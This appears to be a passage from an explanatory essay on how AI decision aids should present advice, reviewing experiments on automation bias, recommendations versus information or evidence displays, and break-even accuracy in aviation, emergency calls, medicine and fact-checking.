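Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which unit should attack which target in a simulated battle. When the software was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more for people who saw recommended choices than for people who saw only organised information, possibly because people had come to trust the recommendations. When the software was wrong more often, its errors reduced accuracy with both designs, and the advantage of showing only information was less clear.

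Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the designs in each from less to more automated. A design counted as more automated if the machine did more of the work within one stage or took over a later stage, such as selecting a decision as well as analysing the information. They then calculated how closely these ranks matched the performance ranks, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

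| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse recovery from a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues also looked at the six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for choosing an action, which is roughly the difference between information and recommendations. In these experiments, more automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They concluded that the risk rises most sharply when the machine starts to choose the action, possibly because people who make choices themselves understand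 the situation better.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The ranks also depend on which differences were statistically significant, so they can't show how large any gain or loss was. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, because these workplaces behave in ways that nobody can work out in advance.

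A breakdown also differs from wrong advice. Onnasch and colleagues measured how well people did a task by hand after the automation stopped working. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish these failures, linking incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. A dead screen makes it obvious that something is wrong, but a mistaken "descend now" looks like a correct one. Onnasch and colleagues did include experiments in which people followed wrong advice, but they counted those errors as a sign of poor awareness. Their breakdown results therefore show mainly that people who leave choices to a machine are less ready to take over. Individual experiments that gave people wrong recommendations provide better evidence of the harm such recommendations cause.

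### How accurate the advice has to be

An aid that does harm when it is wrong can still be worth having if it is right often enough. Four quantities determine how often that is:

- h is the share of cases in which people succeed without help.
- r is the share of cases in which the aid is right.
- s is the share of people's failures that right advice turns into successes.
- w is the share of their successes that wrong advice turns into failures.

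If the aid's mistakes are unrelated to people's own, right advice adds r × (1 − h) × s to the success rate, and wrong advice takes away (1 − r) × h × w. The aid raises the success rate when the gain is larger than the loss, which means when

r / (1 − r) > h / (1 − h) × w / s.

If right and wrong advice are equally persuasive, w equals s, and the aid helps only if it is right more often than people are without it (r > h). The net effect is then s × (r − h), whether or not the aid and the people tend to fail on the same cases.

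The pilots without an aid avoided a stall on 70% of approaches, so h is 0.7. Accurate aid prevented 12 of every 30 stalls, so s is 0.40. Inaccurate aid turned 59 of every 70 safe approaches into stalls, so w is 0.84. The right-hand side is 2.33 × 2.1, or about 4.9, so the aid breaks even when it is right 83% of the time.

The actual aid was right only 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the expected stall rate is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or 39%, compared with 30% for pilots without it. If right and wrong advice had influenced the pilots equally, an aid with 70% accuracy would have left the stall rate unchanged, but wrong advice had about twice as much influence. This calculation assumes that the approaches with accurate and inaccurate advice would have been equally difficult for unaided pilots. It also counts only stalls and leaves out other benefits, such as quicker reactions.

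People may be more likely to follow wrong advice when the aid is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Each mistake by a better aid would then do more harm, but this effect is limited. Even if every inaccurate warning in the icing experiment had ended in a stall, the break-even accuracy would have risen only from 83% to 85%. At 95% accuracy, the stall rate would be at most 22%. Better accuracy would therefore still have helped these pilots, although the remaining errors would have been harder to catch.

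People can also benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are, as long as they can tell when it is wrong. In Vaccaro and colleagues' bird example, an algorithm that was right only 73% of the time raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90%. If its right and wrong advice had been equally persuasive, it would have made people less accurate. If people corrected 80% of their mistakes when the advice was right, and their errors were unrelated to the algorithm's, they could have abandoned only about 10% of their correct answers when it was wrong.

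The same method can compare a command display with a status display. The icing results don't give separate stall rates for the two, so the numbers here are made up. Unaided pilots again stall on 30% of approaches. Pilots with the command display stall on 12% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. With the status display, the figures are 15% and 55%.

| Accuracy of the aid | Stalls with command display | Stalls with status display |
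|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41% | 31% |
| 70% | 34% | 27% |
| 80% | 27% | 23% |
| 90% | 19% | 19% |
| 99% | 13% | 15% |

The status display is better than no aid if it is right more than 62.5% of the time, but the command display has to be right about 75% of the time. Between 75% and 91%, both help, and the status display helps more. The command display is better only above 91%. Compared with the status display, it prevents 3 more stalls per 100 approaches when it is right and causes 30 more when it is wrong, so it has to be right at least ten times as often as it is wrong to be the better aid.

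Time pressure can reverse the result. If pilots had so little time that they stalled on 25% of approaches even with an accurate status display, an accurate command display would prevent 13 more stalls per 100 approaches instead of 3. The command display would then be better at any accuracy above 70%. Bragg and colleagues suggest commands for urgent problems for this reason. People under stress can misjudge a situation when the interpretation is left to them. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this and acted on their own mistaken judgment.

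### Helping people to spot the errors

It is hard to tell from a decision aid's overall accuracy whether it is right in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter argue in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that this is one reason people misjudge when to follow an aid. They tested whether a continually updated display of the system's confidence would help.

The icing figures show how much a confidence display could help. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time on half of the approaches and 45% of the time on the other half, or 70% overall. If pilots follow it on every approach, they stall 39% of the time. If they can see its confidence and ignore it in the less certain half, they stall on about 22% of the approaches where they follow it and 30% of the others. Their overall stall rate is then 26%, compared with 30% without the aid. This works only if the confidence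 display is accurate and pilots can disregard advice that is still on the screen. Leaving out the advice in uncertain cases, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose, would mean pilots don't have to disregard it.

Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's instruction in AI and high-stakes decisions could explain this, but they can't prove it because the cadets were volunteers and differ from the public in other ways. The experiment also did not compare information with recommendations, so it can't show whether trained people still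 need protection from wrong recommendations.

### Biased advice in emergency calls

In the icing experiment, the aid's errors were equally likely to affect any pilot, but an algorithm can also be wrong more often about some groups of people than others. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of the advice affects how much such a bias influences people's decisions.

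The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each participant, they randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

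One group decided without AI. The other four got advice from a language model that was either biased or unbiased. To make the biased version, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 2,000 short sentences. It then suggested the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Two of the groups with AI saw a recommended action, either calling the police or sending medical help. The other two saw a flag for risk of violence when the model would have suggested the police, and no flag otherwise. The participants did not know that the model might be biased, according to *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department.

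The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that a man's race or religion made no difference. An odds ratio of 1.54 for African-American men means that if participants would call the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of otherwise similar African-American men.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
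| Clinicians, Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four odds ratios for the biased instruction are significantly above 1, while none for the biased flag or for decisions without AI differ significantly from 1. Adam's explanation in the MIT EECS article is that an instruction "leaves little room for doubt", while a flag lets people think about the situation for themselves. Medical training gave no clear protection against biased instructions.

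The difference between instructions and flags is less certain than it looks in the table, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. In a rough test using the published confidence intervals, the two displays differ clearly for Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts. For African-American men, the difference could be due to chance among clinicians and is borderline among non-experts (p about 0.07).

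The designs also differed in more than wording. People who saw instructions got a message about every call, but people who saw flags got nothing when the model would have suggested medical help, and a missing flag is easy to overlook. The flag came close to naming an action, because participants knew that a risk of violence was the reason to call the police. Even so, it influenced them much less than the instruction did.

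### Did people judge the flags or ignore them?

People could have avoided the bias by recognising the bad advice or by paying little attention to any advice. If people respond less to all advice, s and w in the break-even formula fall in the same proportion. The advice then does less harm when it is wrong and less good when it is right, but the break-even accuracy stays the same. If people become better at recognising wrong advice, w falls relative to s, so less accurate advice can help them.

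Adam and colleagues also measured how much a suggestion to call the police, whether an instruction or a flag, raised the odds that people would do so:

| Participants | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The non-experts seem to have ignored the flags. Neither the biased nor the unbiased flag had a significant effect on their decisions, although the unbiased instruction almost tripled the odds of a police call. Presenting advice as a flag therefore kept them from following biased advice, but also from using unbiased advice.

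The clinicians may have been more discerning. They responded to the unbiased flag, though less than to the unbiased instruction, and did not respond to the biased flag. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls. A rough test of the gap between 1.57 and 0.87 gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it shows only that the clinicians reacted to how many flags they saw, since the researchers did not tell them which model they had.

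The experiment also can't show how much good advice people missed because of the flags, because it did not score any decisions as right or wrong. The model was "unbiased" only in that it was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. It could still be wrong about which callers were violent, in which case ignoring it might improve decisions. Testing this would require calls with known outcomes.

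An invented example shows how much depends on which explanation is right. Suppose that people without AI make the right decision on 80% of calls, whatever the caller's race. A biased model is right about 95% of white callers and 70% of African-American callers, and four fifths of the callers are white, so it is right 90% of the time overall. The table shows the change in correct decisions, in percentage points, for three ways that people might respond:

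| How people respond | White callers | African-American callers | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: right advice corrects 50% of mistakes, wrong advice spoils 50% of correct decisions | +7.5 | −5.0 | +5.0 |
| Flag that people mostly ignore: 10% and 10% | +1.5 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Flag that people judge well: 30% and 10% | +5.3 | +1.8 | +4.6 |

The instruction gives the best results of the three across all callers, but it makes decisions about African-American callers worse. Ignoring the flag removes most of that harm, but also most of the benefit to everyone else. Only the flag that people judge well helps both groups. A hospital that checked only its model's overall accuracy would find 90%, well above the 80% that people achieve alone, and would miss that the model is less than 80% accurate for one caller in five.

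## Support that shows evidence and withholds the answer

The flag in the emergency-call experiment gave the model's verdict on the caller but no instruction. A designer can leave out the verdict too. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes *evaluative AI*, software that gives evidence for and against each possible answer and lets the person decide which is right.

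Explainable AI tools show why a model produced an output. Most of them justify a recommendation the user has already read, and Miller thinks this is the wrong thing to explain. He describes two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then tells you why. Prudence asks what you are considering and points out its strengths and weaknesses, but never gives an opinion. Only three of the more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence for building tools like Prudence, because Miller also cites an experiment in which people least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

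### Explaining a verdict or testing one

In Miller's main example, a doctor has to choose among seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. Suppose the software rates basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, as most likely.

| | Recommendation with explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor sees first | "Basal cell carcinoma" | Three of the seven diagnoses in bold |
| What she can ask | Why this diagnosis and not another? | What speaks for and against the diagnosis I have in mind? |
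| What she gets | Reasons for basal cell carcinoma and against the others | Evidence on both sides of the diagnosis she picked |
| If she suspects melanoma | Reasons why she is wrong | Reasons why she may be right and why she may be wrong |
| What she decides | Whether to accept the software's answer | Which diagnosis fits best |

In Miller's prototype, a doctor who picks basal cell carcinoma learns that the lesion's colour, its position on the back, its scarring and its occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour count against it. She can then pick melanoma and see the evidence for and against that.

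The argument for this design comes from research on abductive reasoning, in which someone who meets a puzzling fact forms a few hypotheses, looks for evidence that separates them, and settles on the one that fits best. When software gives a recommendation, the doctor has to work out why it said "basal cell carcinoma" as well as what the lesion is. The recommendation also fixes her attention on one option. Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best were those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI supplies that evidence. But Rudolph's finding would equally support a recommendation that came with the evidence against it, which neither column of the table offers.

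Putting three diagnoses in bold also involves a judgment about how bad it would be to miss the others, as a recommendation does. Miller suggests highlighting the options whose probability is close to that of the most likely one, perhaps without showing the probabilities. Suppose melanoma has a 4% chance, just too low to be highlighted. A doctor who would take a tissue sample at any risk above 2% needs to see it, while a doctor whose threshold is 10% does not.

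Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore. Recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several hypotheses probably takes more effort than judging one. The proposal does not specify how software should decide what counts as evidence for each hypothesis. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest borrowing methods from computational argumentation. This branch of AI represents claims, and the arguments for and against them, in a form a computer can evaluate.

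### Tests with house prices and incomes

One existing way to calculate evidence is the *weight of evidence*, which the statistician I. J. Good developed. The weight that a fact e gives to a hypothesis h is

ln [P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false)].

Suppose a third of houses are expensive, so the starting odds are 0.5. If good building quality is three times as common among expensive houses as among others, it has a weight of ln 3, or +1.10. If old age is half as common, it has a weight of ln 0.5, or −0.69. For an old, well-built house, multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.75, or a probability of 43%, provided that the ratio for age also holds among well-built houses. A display can show the two weights as bars and leave out the 43%. This makes the verdict harder to see, but a user can still work out roughly which answer the model favours by adding up the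 bars.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a test of this method in which 302 online participants judged how likely each of 12 houses was to have a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they did not know which price range it referred to. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three ranges. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so lower is better.

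| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People gave the best probabilities when they saw evidence on every option, and they took no more time. But the model was right about only six of the 12 houses, which favours any display that makes people follow it less. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence on all three price ranges made people 21 percentage points less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong and 7 points less likely when it was right. If people kept responding in the same way, the two displays would lead to equally many correct answers with a model that was right 76% of the time,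 and the prediction would lead to more with a better model. The break-even point is probably lower than 76%, because a person who rejects a wrong prediction can still choose another wrong range.

Withholding the prediction did not protect people from misleading evidence. In a follow-up with 95 new participants, all the evidence about a medium price for one house was favourable, and there was strong evidence against a high price. All the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high.

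Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less favourable result. In the study, 375 participants in Germany estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. Participants could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. The model alone had a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.25 for always answering "50%".

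| Display | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Model's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, as Miller proposes | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.15), which is unsurprising with only four judgments per person. Evidence added 10 to 16 seconds, a statistically significant increase. When people had to ask for the evidence, 63% opened all of it for every person they judged. In describing how they had decided, participants without AI mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 in the groups with AI, including those that saw only evidence. Evidence without a verdict seems to have replaced some of people's own reading of the case, just as a recommendation can.

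The number of options may explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. When a question has only two answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so an explained recommendation contains most of the evidence that evaluative AI would show. With three price ranges or seven skin diseases, an explanation of one answer leaves out much more of it.

### Measuring the evidence threshold

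Average accuracy can stay the same while the kind of mistake changes. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell true cases from false ones (their *sensitivity*, d′) from how much evidence they need before saying yes (their *evidence threshold*, or criterion, c). Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true cases to which a person says yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false cases to which the person says yes. The function Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. Then

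d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Suppose an analyst compares files with a suspect's and recognises 70% of the real matches, but also declares a match in 10% of the other cases. Z(70%) is 0.52 and Z(10%) is −1.28, so

d′ = 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80

c = −½ × (0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38.

A positive c means she leans towards saying no. A colleague who finds 90% of the matches and raises false alarms in 30% of the other cases has the same d′ of 1.80, but a c of −0.38. If half of all files are real matches, both analysts are right 80% of the time, but most of her errors are missing guilty people, while most of her colleague's are accusing innocent ones.

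In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare designs. Their 290 British participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present. The puzzles came from a dataset built to include misleading words. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers fixed them in advance so that 70% were right. One group had no AI, and one explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The other three groups saw a recommendation by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations.

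| Design | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration of alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the designs, but all three designs with a recommendation made people more inclined to say that a theme was present. People who saw a recommendation by itself or with an explanation also lowered their threshold for saying so between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while those without AI or without a recommendation did not. People were slowest with the design that had no recommendation, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, and fastest with the recommendation by itself, at 28.9.

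The evidence that withholding the recommendation keeps the threshold from falling is weaker than these results suggest. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. If the groups were of similar size, the gap of 0.10 between the recommendation and the recommendation-free design is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The gap between the recommendation-free design and the recommendation with an explanation is 0.25, or about four standard errors. The clearest result is that an explained recommendation, the usual product of explainable AI, lowers the threshold.

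Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not prevent the shift. Their participants were lay people, however, so the result may not apply to forensic analysts or doctors.

### Is a lower threshold a harm?

Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a bias. Whether it makes people's decisions worse depends on their starting threshold, and these participants were very cautious, with an estimated baseline c of 1.16. Calculating error rates from c also requires d′, so the next table uses an assumed d′ of 1 for every design, along with the measured changes in c.

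| Design | c | Themes found | False alarms | Correct, if half the puzzles have a theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.16 | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| Evidence without a recommendation | 1.07 | 28% | 6% | 61% |
| Recommendation | 0.97 | 32% | 7% | 62% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.82 | 37% | 9% | 64% |
| *Neutral threshold* | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |

Without AI, people would miss three quarters of the themes. The explained recommendation moves them towards the neutral threshold, and they get more answers right. They find 12 more themes per 100 puzzles that have one, and raise about 4.5 more false alarms per 100 puzzles that don't. That is an improvement unless a false alarm is at least 2.7 times as bad as a miss.

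The general rule for the best threshold uses the same cost ratio as the cut-off for bail decisions:

best c = (1/d′) × ln [(cost of a false alarm × share of false cases) / (cost of a miss × share of true cases)].

If true and false cases are equally common and d′ is 1, a threshold c of 1.16 is optimal when a false alarm is 3.2 times as bad as a miss. It is also nearly optimal if both mistakes are equally bad but only a quarter of the puzzles contain a theme. Benk and Miller do not report how many of their puzzles contained a theme, so their results cannot show whether the lower threshold helped or hurt. In the forensic work that inspired their experiment, a false match could send an innocent person to prison, so the analyst may be right to demand strong evidence. In cancer screening, a miss is the worse mistake, so a recommendation that lowered the doctor's threshold could save lives.

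The shift can occur without a change in how people weigh evidence. Suppose someone with the baseline threshold copies the AI's answer on one puzzle in nine and decides the others as before. If the AI is right 70% of the time on both kinds of puzzle, it answers "present" far more often than this cautious person. Copying would lower c by 0.19, the measured change for the bare recommendation, while d′ would fall only from 1 to 0.92. Copying on two puzzles in nine would lower c by 0.34. A change in c can therefore mean that people accept weaker evidence in every case, or that they sometimes stop looking at the evidence. A warning about false alarms would suit the first problem, and a slower procedure would suit the second.

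### Trauma teams against the clock

Emergency doctors rarely have time to go through hypotheses one by one. Mastrianni and colleagues tested their two displays on 35 surgeons, doctors and other trained staff from six American health systems. Each participant judged 12 recorded cases based on real injured children, which the researchers chose because they were hard. A voice described each case for about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other treatments. After excluding one person who had technical problems, the researchers analysed 816 decisions about transfusion and brain surgery.

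Every participant did three cases without AI, three with a display that collected and highlighted the findings as the voice reported them, and six with that display plus recommendations. The results are odds ratios for making the correct decision:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
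| Information and recommendations, against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

If people get a decision right half the time without AI, an odds ratio of 1.80 corresponds to 64% accuracy and one of 1.26 to 56%. Only the combination of information and recommendations clearly beat no AI. Its advantage over information alone was not significant (p = 0.15), so the experiment does not show that the recommendations improved decisions.

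The timing of the recommendations adds to the doubt. They appeared only when the voice had finished, since the software would not have all the findings before then. By that point, participants had often made up their minds. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. After a correct recommendation appeared, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept their wrong answer 51 times. After an incorrect one, they changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice.

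| When participants chose their final answer | No AI | Information | Information and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the voice was still speaking | 56% correct | 55% correct | 64% correct |
| After it had finished | 55% correct | 65% correct | 68% correct |

The two AI displays gave the same support until the voice finished, yet early answers were 9 percentage points better in the cases that would later have recommendations. Part of that gap arises because people who corrected an early mistake after a recommendation were counted in the lower row, but there were too few of them to explain all of it. The rest may be due to chance or a difference between cases. In the lower row, where recommendations could have their effect, the two displays differ by only 3 points.

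The researchers made 75% of the recommendations correct and told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. By the break-even rule for advice, 75% accuracy should have helped people who were right only about 56% of the time on their own, as long as wrong advice was no more persuasive than right advice. Participants would have done better by copying every recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations (p = 0.47), which suggests that participants did not follow the recommendations closely.

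The late arrival may also have had a benefit. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people who see an AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis defer to the model more, and suggests asking for their hypothesis first. The trauma display's delay unintentionally gave participants time to decide for themselves, and several said that a conflicting recommendation then made them stop and reconsider.

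No group saw recommendations without the information display, so the experiment can't show whether a plain "transfuse" would have done as well as the full screen. The recommendations also came with the predicted risk for each treatment, so the 1.44 measures the combined effect of adding the predicted risks and the recommended action, and the risks may account for part of it.

Most participants treated the recommendation differently from other evidence. Eighteen said they considered the recommendations, and 12 said they ignored them. Some feared that going against one would lead to legal trouble or distrust within the team, the kind of consequence McLaughlin and Spiess describe. A surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". Few participants had similar worries about the information display, and one called it "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues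 see a risk in this lack of concern, because a summary can also mislead by stressing the wrong finding or leaving out one that nobody has checked yet.

### What trials in hospitals found

Trials of working hospital software support recommendations more strongly. In 2005, Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed trials of clinical decision support and found that giving a recommendation, rather than just an assessment of the patient, was associated with success. *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients* summarises the review and adds that successful systems also fitted into the normal workflow and gave their advice at the time and place of the decision. Designers came to use these features as a guide. *Quality of prenatal and maternal care* describes a system for maternity care in rural Africa whose developers checked their software against each feature.

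The review compared different systems in different hospitals. Systems that recommended actions may have differed in many other ways from those that only assessed patients, so the association doesn't show that rewording an assessment as a recommendation would improve it. Later reviews have had trouble separating the features. *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing* (Mollon, Chong and colleagues, 2009) set out to test 28 features of software that helps doctors prescribe drugs, but only 41 randomised trials met its criteria, too few to show much about any single feature. In 2011, Roshanov and colleagues found 55 trials of software for chronic illness, but their review asked whether such systems improve care, not which kind of output works best.

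The hospital trials and the laboratory experiments also measure success differently. Many clinical systems remind busy doctors to do something they already know they should do, such as ordering a routine test. Their likely mistake is forgetting, which "order the test" corrects more directly than a note that the last result is a year old. Laboratory participants have nothing to forget, because the question in front of them is the whole task. That difference could explain why recommendations look better in clinics than in experiments on judgment, although none of these reviews tested that explanation.

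### Evidence in fact-checking

People checking a factual claim can read the evidence for themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction uses. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty, and two documents that participants could open. Depending on their group, participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or neither. The model was wrong on half the claims. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research.

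Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, people clicked on only 10 to 28% of the links, so having the text on the same screen probably matters a lot. Participants used the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Counting the use of a right verdict as a hit and the use of a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.0 and c is −0.13. Participants could therefore tell right verdicts from wrong ones moderately well and were only slightly inclined to accept verdicts overall.

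The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, but people read less when they had an explanation. Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time without one, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People seem to have used the plain-language explanation as a substitute for the source. Because the researchers had removed the publishers' names, people also looked for signs of reliability in the documents themselves, and some took statistics as a reason to believe a document.

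The experiment provides little evidence about withholding the answer, since every participant saw the model's verdict. A small pilot study is more relevant. In its first version, people decided whether a claim was true or false, with no time limit. The first three participants spent their time on the documents and often ignored the verdict and the explanation. To make people pay attention to the AI, Warren and colleagues then changed the question to whether to use its verdict and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Three people are too few to prove anything, but their behavior suggests that a verdict matters less to someone who has the sources at hand and enough time to read them.

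### Time pressure and the type of task

In Benk and Miller's puzzles, people took about 20 seconds longer per decision with the recommendation-free design than with the recommendation. At those speeds, a person would complete about 125 puzzles an hour with the recommendation and 74 without it, with no detectable difference in accuracy. An office that handles thousands of routine files would need a good reason to accept the slower pace. It might have one if false matches do serious harm, or if staff lose skills when they rely on recommendations. Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned more from explanations given without a recommendation.

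In an emergency, a slower design delays treatment, but recommendations have drawbacks too. The trauma participants made about half of their first decisions before hearing the results of the physical examination. A recommendation at that point could still have changed what they did, but the software would have had to base it on incomplete findings. By the time it had all the findings, participants had already made a third of their decisions. In the icing experiment, the pilots' aid gave its answer at once but was often wrong. Under time pressure, recommendations help most when the software can be accurate early. Otherwise the doctor may get more from a display that organises the findings as they come in.

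Evidence is also more useful when the user can check it. A fact-checker can read a document and see that it contradicts the model's verdict. In the house-price and income tasks, the evidence was the model's own weights, and participants could not test whether the model had given the right weight to an old building or a university degree. When users can't test the evidence, withholding the verdict leaves them to combine numbers that they must take on trust and that the model could have combined more accurately.

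Software can also give a decision maker under time pressure information for deciding whether to act now or wait, rather than a verdict or a list of arguments. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that it could show a trauma team how likely a pending scan is to change the recommendation, how long the scan will take, and how the patient's condition may change in the meantime. The displays in their experiment left the choice between acting and waiting entirely to the doctor.

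## Effort and learning

Recommendations saved people time in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, but people use some of the time they spend on a decision to gather information and practise their skills. A doctor who examines a patient herself may notice something the software has no record of, and she stays practised at examining patients. In the two-signal bail example, the judge got her courtroom evidence without effort, whatever the software showed her. If she has to work for that evidence, advice can change how much of it she collects.

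### How advice can stop a useful investigation

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision maker who chooses how much to investigate. She starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these by Bayes' rule when she sees the AI's output, which takes her no effort to get. She then chooses an investigation, which does take effort, updates again and acts.

The effort an investigation takes depends on how much uncertainty it removes. In their main example, Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the possibilities, which is 0 when the decision-maker is certain. She picks the investigation whose benefit to her decision exceeds the effort by the most. Chen and colleagues then judge the quality of her final decisions without subtracting her effort, because outsiders often can't observe it.

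In the example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30% of patients with a mild illness and 3 for the 10% with a severe one. For the other 60% it is dangerous and worth −3. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor's entropy at the start is 0.90, so certainty about every patient would take 0.90 in effort and bring only 0.60. She settles for a partial investigation that takes 0.24 in effort.

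Suppose software tells her, without error, whether each patient's illness is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, the patient has a one in three chance of being mildly ill and a two in three chance of being someone the treatment would harm. Finding out which would take effort worth 0.64 and bring a benefit of at most 0.33, and no partial investigation is worth the effort either. She therefore stops investigating and leaves all these patients untreated.

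| | No software | Software identifies severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients treated | 44% | 0% |
| Patients treated who should not be | 1% | 0% |
| Severe patients treated | 86% | 100% |
| Value of decisions, per patient | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

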